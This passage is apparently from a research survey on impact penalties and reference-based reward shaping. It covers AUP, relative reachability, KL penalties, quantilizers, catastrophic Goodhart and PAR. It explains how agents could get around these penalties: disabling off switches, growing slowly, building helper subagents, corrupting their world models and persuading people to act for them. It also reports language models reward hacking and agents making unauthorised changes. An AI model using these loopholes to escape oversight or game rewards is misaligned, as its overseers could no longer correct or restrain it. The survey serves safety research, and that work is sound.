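where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. (This γ can differ from the one that discounts rewards.) If γ is 1, this is simply the agent's best chance of ever getting there. *Unreachability* is then 1 − R(now; default).

The trouble is that any irreversible change gives the maximum score of 1. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can break a hundred at no extra cost. *Relative reachability* avoids this by looking at every state, not just the default one:

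d = average over all states s of max(R(default; s) − R(now; s), 0)

It measures how much harder possible states have become to reach, on average. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

Suppose only the factory's two machines can change, and each either works or is permanently broken. The factory then has four possible states, and the agent can reach all of them when both machines work. The table shows the two measures with γ = 1.

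| Machines the agent breaks | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

Relative reachability charges an agent more for breaking both machines than for breaking one. But each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the first adds 0.5 to the charge, the second 0.25 and the tenth only about 0.001. In a factory with a hundred machines, an agent that had broken ten would be charged almost nothing more for breaking the other ninety. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care more about.

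*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it learns how well it could do at each one if it tried. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest return it could get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

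λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose the factory has two auxiliary rewards, one for each machine, and each gives 1 point for every day its machine runs. With γ = 0.9, each reward has a value of 10. Breaking one machine reduces one value from 10 to 0 and doesn't change the other, so the agent's penalty is λ × 10/20, or 0.5λ. The penalty for breaking both is λ.

Turner and colleagues expect this to protect things the designer forgot to mention, because the same events affect many goals. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including whatever the owner really wants.

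### Why the penalty should restrain power

AUP penalises increases in ability as well as decreases. If the factory agent found a way to double the value it could get from each auxiliary reward, the total would rise from 20 to 40 and the penalty would be λ, the same as for destroying both machines. Relative reachability would give no penalty for this if every state remained as easy to reach as before.

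Money, equipment and other sources of power help with almost any goal, so an agent that acquires them raises almost every auxiliary value and is penalised for it. The designer therefore doesn't have to list the ways of gaining power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, presents AUP as a way to build capable agents that don't seek power, even if nobody has worked out how to give them human values.

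The clearest case is an agent that could hide from an owner who is about to switch it off. The agent can't achieve anything once it is off, so hiding raises all its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing. A penalty for decreases alone would allow this, but AUP penalises increases too.

This protection also depends on how far ahead the comparison runs. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and the only auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, that reward is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch at once. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so the reward is worth 249 and the charge is based on a difference of only 1. If the comparison runs forward to the time when an idle agent would be off, the difference is about 250.

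Charging for increases has a cost too. Krakovna and colleagues note that it can discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

The agent can also reduce the charge by growing slowly, because the stepwise baseline moves with it. Suppose its auxiliary values are proportional to the number of machines it owns. Going from 10 machines to 100 in one step raises these values by 900%, so the charge is 9λ. If the agent instead adds one machine a day until it has 100, the charge is λ/10 for the first machine and λ/99 for the last, and about 2.3λ in total.

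### Which versions passed the tests?

Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with each combination of baseline and measure. They used the sushi and vase grids, and another grid in which the agent should avoid pushing a box into a corner. That grid is much like the Sokoban task in which SFELLA mostly failed.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
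| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Mixed | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Mixed | Pass |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Mostly fail | Pass |
| Stepwise | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
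| Stepwise | Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

One of these passes is an accident. In the sushi grid, the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so unreachability is always at its maximum and the agent gains nothing by interfering.

The results are mixed because they depend on the discount factor and on whether the measure counts only decreases. When the discount factor γ is 1, relative reachability penalises only irreversible losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

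An agent with no penalty did well in two of the three grids. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour, it scored 0.8 in the sushi grid, 0.98 in the vase grid and 0 in the box grid. So the sushi and vase grids mainly test whether a penalty causes harm that wouldn't otherwise happen.

Krakovna and colleagues also helped the agents by tuning λ. For each penalty in each grid, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance measure that included safety. The results therefore show that a good value of λ exists in these grids, but a designer who didn't already know what the agent should avoid would have to find that value another way.

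Naiff and Goel discuss the obvious method of starting with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works if there is a range of values where the agent is both useful and safe. That range may be narrow, or people may not notice that they have left it, because the agent can foresee long-term effects that they can't.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, four of them from earlier research. The agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the off-switch grid, the agent can't both reach its goal and leave the switch alone, so the best outcome is that it accepts being switched off.

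| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, planning ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned by trial and error | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
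| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In these tests, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalised only decreases in reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised changes in both directions.

The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead. The agent that learned by trial and error compared actions over a single step, so it failed the off-switch test. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that level it was useless because reaching the goal lowered its score. Reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and incurs a penalty of λ. Finishing is therefore worth 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the standard setting of λ = 0.67 but −0.2 at λ = 1.2.

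AUP needed surprisingly little information about what to protect. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough.

### A larger test

These grids have dozens of states at most, and computing reachability between every pair of states soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, and said that both kinds of penalty needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, survive or die according to how many living neighbours each cell has. The agent walks around and creates or destroys cells to earn points. It should leave green patterns alone, although they earn it no points.

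*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled AUP up to these worlds, which have billions of states, using a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to summarise the agent's observations as one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how to raise that number. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained on the real task, with a penalty for changing its ability to raise that number.

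The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of each episode with where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with PPO trained on the ordinary reward.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of plain PPO's | Reward, compared with plain PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
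| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The first figure may make the method look better than it is. In a separate comparison of settings on the same task, the standard version of AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO and earned 98% as much reward.

The researchers also tried charging the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state. When nothing moved on its own, this protected green cells better than AUP did in two tasks, though the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically, which is a known problem with using the starting state as a baseline in worlds that change by themselves.

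It is surprising that a penalty could raise an agent's ordinary reward, since a perfect maximiser would earn no more of it with a penalty than without one. But PPO doesn't find the perfect policy, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided its learning, much as a shaping bonus does. When they raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

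SafeLife tests whether an agent breaks things, but it gives the agent little chance to gain power. It therefore doesn't test AUP's penalty on gaining power, which should be the part that matters most for very capable agents.

### The helper loophole

AUP measures what the agent could do, which isn't always a good guide to what will happen. Stuart Armstrong shows this in a blog post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*.

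In Armstrong's example, a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. The corridor has alcoves along it, and a robot that enters one gains the power to teleport anywhere. To discourage this, the designer adds an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that reward is worth 0.73 when the robot is two moves from an alcove and 0.81 when it is one move away. If the penalty weight λ is large enough, the robot stays out of the alcoves and zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest one.

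Suppose the robot can build a helper from parts lying around. Building it doesn't change the robot's own distance from the alcove, so the robot gets no penalty. The robot then does nothing for ever, which is never penalised under the stepwise baseline. Meanwhile the helper walks into the alcove, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button. The robot does better this way whenever walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

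A robot can avoid the penalty for switching on a powerful helper by programming the helper in the right way. The penalty depends on how well the robot would do if it started pursuing the auxiliary reward by heading for the red button, and switching on the helper should normally change that. So the robot programs the helper to respond if it ever heads for the button, helping or hindering it just enough to keep its result the same. The helper can do what it likes the rest of the time, which is always, because the robot never heads for the button.

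In a longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong argues that the problem doesn't really depend on helpers, because an agent can avoid any penalty on its future options by restricting those options itself. In one example, the agent would normally be penalised for walking past a button, because it could easily turn and press it. If it first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk past without penalty.

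How much a helper weakens the penalty depends on the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, a helper can defeat every measure discussed here, because an idle agent is never penalised. With the inaction baseline, a penalty for losing abilities still works. For example, if the agent has to give its own legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the button itself, so it either incurs the penalty or keeps the helper under its orders. A penalty for gaining abilities mostly fails. Armstrong therefore considers the loophole more damaging to AUP, which tries to limit power, than to relative reachability, which tries to preserve options.

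Designers therefore have to choose between two flawed baselines. The stepwise baseline did best in the small grids, where the agent had nothing to build a helper from, but it is the easiest for a helper to defeat. The inaction baseline is harder for a helper to defeat, but it gives the agent a reason to put the vase back.

### Can anyone close the loophole?

In a comment on Armstrong's first post, Turner accepted the problem and called it the main remaining challenge in measuring impact, because an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking what it can really do. Another commenter, Flo, doubted that the helper would have so much freedom, because weakening the original agent should incur a large penalty. Armstrong replied that the penalty depends only on the original agent's measured abilities, so the helper can gain any amount of power without penalty as long as it keeps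 those abilities steady.

Holtman, commenting on the longer post, attributed the loophole to AUP treating helpers and people alike. He expected that a robust measure would need to include specific facts about the agent's environment. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures already worked in complex environments. I find this unconvincing as a reply to Armstrong, because the agents in those environments couldn't build anything like a helper.

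One proposed fix measures the agent's ability to earn its own main reward instead of a random one. A helper that held this ability steady would also stop the agent from getting better at earning that reward, so the agent would have little reason to build one. But the agent can still exploit the comparison with doing nothing. It can program the helper to waste a turn if it is ready on time and to start at once if it is a turn late. Pausing for a turn then makes no difference to the expected reward, so continuing the work incurs no penalty.

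This fix also removes much of the protection against ordinary side effects. An agent whose job is to design viruses would be penalised for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at the job, but not for letting a virus escape, if a pandemic didn't help it design more.

Another approach is to measure the world directly. Naiff and Goel describe an earlier proposal, co-written by Armstrong, to track billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise the agent for any difference from the default. With the inaction baseline, the penalty applies whether the agent or its helper caused the difference. But someone has to decide which facts matter. If the agent's actions tilt the Earth's orbit very slightly, the planets could be far from their default positions in a billion years, and a measure based on displaced mass would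 treat that as a far larger change than killing everyone on Earth.

All these penalties also rely on the agent's own predictions of what its action will do and what would have happened otherwise. Naiff and Goel warn that this gives the agent an incentive to corrupt its model of the world until its plans appear harmless. They consider this incentive stronger than the one for ordinary reward tampering, because an agent that evades the penalty can then pursue goals in the real world with fewer restrictions. They also point out that the agent could persuade a person to act for it, which would serve the same purpose as building a helper.

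### Side effects in language-model agents

Agents built from language models have side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they changed something without permission in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where they achieved what the user had asked for. Ambiguous instructions made this more likely, but the rate still averaged 8.4% in unambiguous tasks that contained a trap.

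The test defines what the user has authorised for each task, instead of using the world without the agent as its standard. This avoids a problem with the inaction baseline, under which a meeting the user asked for and a meeting the agent deleted by mistake both count as changes. But someone has to specify what is authorised for every task, and impact penalties are supposed to save that work.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that most research on these agents measures side effects or blocks risky actions as they happen. Its own method instead trains agents using examples of actions they must not take. This is closer to an impact penalty, but the designer still has to supply the bad examples. None of the trained versions learned to ask for clarification in new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. A more common baseline in language-model training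 is a reference policy, which penalises the model for behaving differently from before, whatever effect that has on the world.

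## Do language models hack less when rewarded relative to a reference?

Developers often finish training a chatbot with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The score it gives each answer becomes the chatbot's reward. Because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, it overrates some bad answers, and training can teach the chatbot to give them.

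Developers can use a reference to limit hacking in two ways. They can penalise the chatbot for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They can also compare each answer's score with the score of a reference answer, which the earlier model gave to the same question. Both methods have reduced hacking in experiments on small models. But the effect depends on how strong the penalty is and how the reward behaves at high scores, and resetting the reference during training can undo it.

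### Charging a model for drifting

With a reference policy π₀, the trained policy π maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over every possible answer y. For each answer, this takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, then averages over the answers the trained model gives. If the two models behave identically, the KL divergence is 0. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in 1,000 tries, it is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

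The best policy under this penalty has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the derivative of the objective to zero:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Each answer starts with its old probability, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to ordinary answers and 10 points to an answer full of impressive jargon, which the reference model writes once in 1,000 answers. The table shows how often the best policy hacks. The last column covers a separate case with no available hack, where the reference model gives a better answer, worth 2 points, 10% of the time.

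| β | Jargon answers | Better answers, if there is no hack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 13% |
| 1.3 | 50% | 19% |
| 1 | 89% | 23% |

Always hacking earns 9 extra points but incurs a penalty of 6.9β, so hacking dominates once β falls below about 1.3. A β of 3 prevents most of the hacking but also most of the improvement.

The KL penalty measures how far the model's word choices depart from the reference model's, not how much harm they do. A command that deletes a failing test might be five tokens long. If the reference model would choose each token a quarter of the time, always writing that command adds only 6.9 to the KL divergence. A harmless change of style that adds 0.1 per token adds 50 over 500 tokens.

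The KL divergence does have an advantage over some other measures of distance. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that it is infinite if the trained model ever does something that the reference policy never would. They compare it with total variation, which measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. A 5% limit on total variation would let a model use the highest-scoring hack 5% of the time, even if the reference policy never used it.

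### Quantilizers

Under a KL penalty, a large enough reward can lead the best policy to choose almost any behaviour that has a nonzero probability under the reference model. If the jargon answer earned 100 points instead of 10, the best policy would give it nearly every time, even at β = 3. A *quantilizer* avoids this because its choices don't depend on how large the highest rewards are.

The idea of a quantilizer comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an alternative to maximising, using the example of an agent that might crash the stock market while trying to make money on it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the actions the reference policy might choose, ranks them by proxy reward, and keeps those that make up the top 10% of the probability. It then picks one at random, in proportion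 to the original probabilities.

No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The jargon answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, whether it earns 10 points or 10 million. The same factor limits the expected harm. If each jargon answer does 50 points of harm that the reward model doesn't measure, the reference policy does 0.05 points of harm on average and the quantilizer does 0.5.

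Developers can get a similar limit by having the reference model write ten answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. This makes any given answer at most ten times as likely as it would be if the reference model wrote only one.

The limit provides less protection over many decisions. A model that hacks 1% of the time has a 63% chance of hacking at least once in 100 answers. If the quantilizer chooses each step of a plan separately, the factors for each step multiply, so a three-step plan could become 1,000 times as likely. The limit also applies to excellent answers, so an answer that the reference policy would give once in a million tries can't become more common than once in 100,000.

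Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, explains that quantilization's guarantee requires a limit on how much good the proxy can overlook. Without one, the reference policy might do great harm half the time and great good the other half, averaging zero, and the top 10% of actions ranked by the proxy might all be harmful. If the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only an exact copy of the reference policy has a guarantee.

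Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with human demonstrations. The ordinary reinforcement learners all hacked the proxy. One was supposed to drive a car out of a valley but stayed on the hillside, because it earned points for being further to the right. Another, controlling a one-legged robot, earned points for leaning forward and fell over. The third, playing video pinball, trapped the ball between two bumpers.

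The quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only on the robot task, where copying the top 1% of demonstrations worked much better than copying them all. On the car and pinball tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help. This may be partly because the agents only approximated a quantilizer, by learning from a limited set of demonstrations.

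A related method helps when the reward signal is wrong in some states. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent chooses at random among states with high rewards instead of heading for the highest. If one of ten such states gives a false reading, the agent chooses it a tenth of the time, while a maximiser might go there every time. The method's guarantee is weaker if the agent has to spend much of its time travelling between these states.

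### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. In its model, each score is the true value plus an error. The errors are *heavy-tailed* if large ones become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the reference model has a 1/t³ probability of giving an answer with a false score of t. The trained model behaves like the reference model, except that it gives this answer with probability 10/t. This always adds about 10 points to its average reward, but its KL divergence from the reference model depends on t.

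| False score | Old probability | New probability | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

With a large enough false score, the model can gain the 10 points with almost no penalty. It could gain 1,000 points in the same way, so no value of β prevents this. The true value of its answers barely changes, because it nearly always behaves like the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this rise in reward without real improvement *catastrophic Goodhart*.

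If the errors are light-tailed, the model can't gain the extra reward while keeping the KL divergence close to zero. With an old probability of e^(−t) instead of 1/t³, gaining the same 10 points would require a KL divergence of nearly 10, however large t was. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also unrelated to the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit.

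They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One scored random text, and the other scored both random text and answers from a Llama chatbot. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A chatbot that used the best result 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. But light tails don't prevent ordinary reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models are related to true quality, and that the largest errors therefore tend to be on bad answers. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

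### A reference that only predicts people

The reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen and colleagues argue that this weakens the penalty, because a careful predictor has to allow for things that people would never do. A human teacher might never ignore a student, but a limited number of lessons isn't enough evidence to rule that out, so a model trained on them might give silence a 1% chance. A chatbot that stays silent 1% of the time and otherwise matches the predictor then has a KL divergence of zero from the predictor but an infinite one from the teacher.

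Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that assigns some weight to every computer program, much like the agent in Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs design. One of those programs behaves like a person until some event happens for the first time, and then maximises reward. Until then, it fits the evidence as well as an ordinary model of a person does. If its description is 20 bits longer, the predictor gives it about a millionth of the weight. An agent that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore has a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues.

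Programs like this make the Golden Handcuffs agent cautious, but here they allow an agent to do something drastic. More training data helps very slowly, because it only rules out events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and they trained an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With the usual KL penalty, either the reward outweighed the penalty or the agent learned almost nothing, so they gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead.

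With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns, because the predictor gave silence a low probability at first. Once both sides had been silent for a while, the predictor gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With a budget of 10, it fell silent less consistently.

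GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained model's conversations better than the agent's in 84.7% of comparisons when the budget was 10 and 88.7% when it was 20. A budget of 10 lets an agent consistently do something the reference model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers repeatedly says nothing to a student who is talking to them.

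Making the conversations longer with the same budget lowered the average KL per token but did not make silent turns less frequent. With the larger budget, silent turns became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a better reference policy, which considers several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0%, the policy gives it 0%, so the agent can never take it. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. In theory, this restrains the agent at least as strongly as comparing it with the real person would. But nobody knows how to compute such a policy efficiently, so they couldn't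 test it.

### Do developers still use the penalty?

In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with this kind of penalty. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still described it as part of standard RLHF, but some later versions of GRPO leave it out.

The penalty is less needed when a program checks whether an answer is correct, because such a check doesn't become less reliable as the model's style changes. However, Wang and colleagues warn that a model may guess the right answer and invent the reasoning, which the check can miss. Companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so it is hard to tell how many still use the penalty or how strong it is.

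### Comparing answers with a reference answer

The simplest way to use a reference answer is to subtract its score from the chatbot's. In the *contrastive rewards* of Shen and colleagues (2024), the reference model writes several answers to each question, and the chatbot's reward is the score of its own answer minus the average score of the reference answers.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward may make training steadier, but the baseline is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't make hacking less attractive. At β = 1, the jargon answer still appears 89% of the time.

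*Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses a curved scale. It learns from answers that people have marked as good or bad, without a separate reward model. For each answer, it divides the chatbot's probability of giving that answer by the reference model's probability and takes the logarithm. It then compares the result with an estimate of the KL divergence, which is the average of the same quantity over the chatbot's own answers.

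Good answers score higher the further they are above this reference point, and bad answers score higher the further they are below it. Both scores level off along an S-shaped curve, an idea that KTO borrows from prospect theory. The reference point moves as the chatbot changes, but each training step treats it as fixed, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for shifting it. KTO has no reward model to exploit, but the chatbot can still learn the mistakes people make when labelling answers as good or bad.

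Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, combine a reward model with an S-shaped curve. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives each answer the reward

σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the chatbot's answer to the reference answer. If the reference answer is worth 1 point, the rewards are as follows.

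| Answer | Plain reward | PAR reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.50 |
| Better | 2 | 0.73 |
| Jargon | 10 | 0.9999 |
| Extreme hack | 1,000 | 1.00 |

At β = 1, PAR cuts the frequency of the jargon answer from 89% to about 0.2%. Part of this drop comes from scale, because PAR shrinks all reward differences and so makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. A fairer comparison lowers β to 0.23, where a better answer gets the same boost as it did from the plain reward at β = 1. The jargon answer still appears only about 0.9% of the time, so most of the benefit comes from the bend in PAR's reward curve. The hack gains nine times as much reward as the real improvement under the plain reward, but only about twice as much under PAR.

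The hack still scores highest, though, so it returns when the penalty is weak enough. At β = 0.05, the hack appears about 96% of the time.

PAR compresses each answer's score before averaging. The order matters because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, one enormous score can still dominate the average if the plain scores are averaged first and the result is then compressed. They also warn that limiting reward can be a mistake. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

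### How PAR performed in training

Fu and colleagues first trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. Their reward model picked the better of two answers about 70% of the time. They compared PAR with the plain reward and seven other methods.

The table shows results after one pass through the data. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often DeepSeek-V3, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. MT-Bench is a set of test conversations, which the same judge scored out of 10.

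| Method | Change to the reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50% | 4.56 |
| Plain | None | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Meanstd | Subtracts the running average and divides by the spread | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clip | Limits scores to one standard deviation from the running average | 0% | 1.26 |
| ODIN | Tries to remove the effect of length | 0% | 1.36 |
| Reg | Adds a penalty when training the reward model | 0% | 1.45 |
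| LSC | Levels off above a high reference score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM | Averages five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Minmax | Rescales between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | Uses σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With the plain reward, the model's score kept rising while its answers got worse. In one example from this run, a user asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace and got a string of phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. In a second set of experiments, another model, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with that of a trip to Las Vegas, wrote at length about beaches without comparing the two.

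Subtracting a running average didn't prevent this, as the theory predicts. Clip's failure is more surprising, because Clip does limit the reward. Its limits follow the running average, so they may have risen as the model hacked more. But Minmax's limits also move, and it did well, so moving limits can't be the whole explanation.

Capping the plain reward at a fixed level also reduced hacking, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. Both changes lowered the reward model's score but improved the judge's ratings of the answers.

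PAR worked about as well with one reference answer as with ten, but using σ(r) without any reference was substantially worse. The chatbot starts out as a copy of the reference model, so subtracting the reference score puts its early answers on the steepest part of the sigmoid curve, where it learns fastest.

The flat part of PAR's reward curve limits how much the model gains from very high scores, which were the least reliable. The reward model's predictions matched the judge's preferences fairly well up to a predicted win rate of about 80%, but not beyond that. PAR still gives slightly more reward for going from 80% to 100%, so some incentive to enter the unreliable range remains. During a second pass through the training data, WARM and Minmax got worse, while PAR stayed fairly stable.

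These results are better than the formula for the best policy suggests. The standard KL coefficient in these experiments was 0.005, and at that strength the best policy in the jargon example would hack almost every time, even with PAR. The model probably did well because it never got close to the best policy. Fu and colleagues argue that limited rewards keep the network that predicts future reward (the *critic*) stable, which prevents wild changes to the chatbot.

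### Where PAR helped less

In the second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the plain reward on four models, using conversations from another dataset, HH-RLHF. With PPO, the plain reward led to hacking in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with the plain reward but stayed stable with PAR. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, showed no clear hacking with either reward.

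PAR made less difference with GRPO. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the plain reward, and ended at about 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with the plain reward, at 84%, compared with 81% with PAR.

Fu and colleagues see this as support for their explanation, because GRPO has no critic to stabilise. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which may partly undo the way PAR levels off at high scores. If two answers score 8 and 10 and the reference scores 1, their PAR rewards are 0.9991 and 0.9999. In a group of just those two answers, GRPO would turn these rewards into −1 and +1, the same values it would produce from the plain scores.

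Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a simpler method, sometimes worked better than either reward. It learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, while keeping the chatbot close to a fixed reference model. With Llama3.1-8B, DPO reached a win rate of about 74%.

To check GPT-5-nano, the automatic judge in these experiments, two of the authors compared 200 pairs of answers from a PAR run. One preferred the trained model in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. This is reassuring, but the check was small and the two raters weren't independent of the project.

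PAR also did little to improve the best version of the model produced during training. Its main benefit was keeping the model good for longer, which gives developers more time to notice that the score has levelled off and stop training. All the experiments used ordinary conversations, so they don't show whether PAR helps with reasoning tasks.

### What happens when the reference moves?

A fixed reference policy eventually holds back real improvement as well as hacking. Developers may therefore be tempted to replace the reference with the latest version of the model and continue training, but this weakens the penalty.

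In the jargon example with β = 3, the best policy hacks 2% of the time after the first round. If each round's best policy becomes the reference for the next, the rate rises to 29% after the second round and 89% after the third. In general, n rounds with a penalty of β lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty of β/n. Each round's penalty covers only the latest change. Similarly, an agent with a stepwise impact penalty can reduce its penalty by growing slowly.

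Quantilizers have the same problem. Repeatedly taking the top 10% of answers raises the jargon answer's share from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100%. Developers could avoid this by checking the model before each reset. A hack that appears in 2% of answers has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 200, but someone has to recognise it as a hack.

Updating PAR's reference answers restores the incentive to keep raising the score. If a model's answers score 6 and the reference answers still score 1, the next point adds 0.004 to the reward. If the reference answers also score 6, the next point adds 0.23, about 55 times as much. Fu and colleagues kept their reference model fixed, so their results don't show the effect of updating it.

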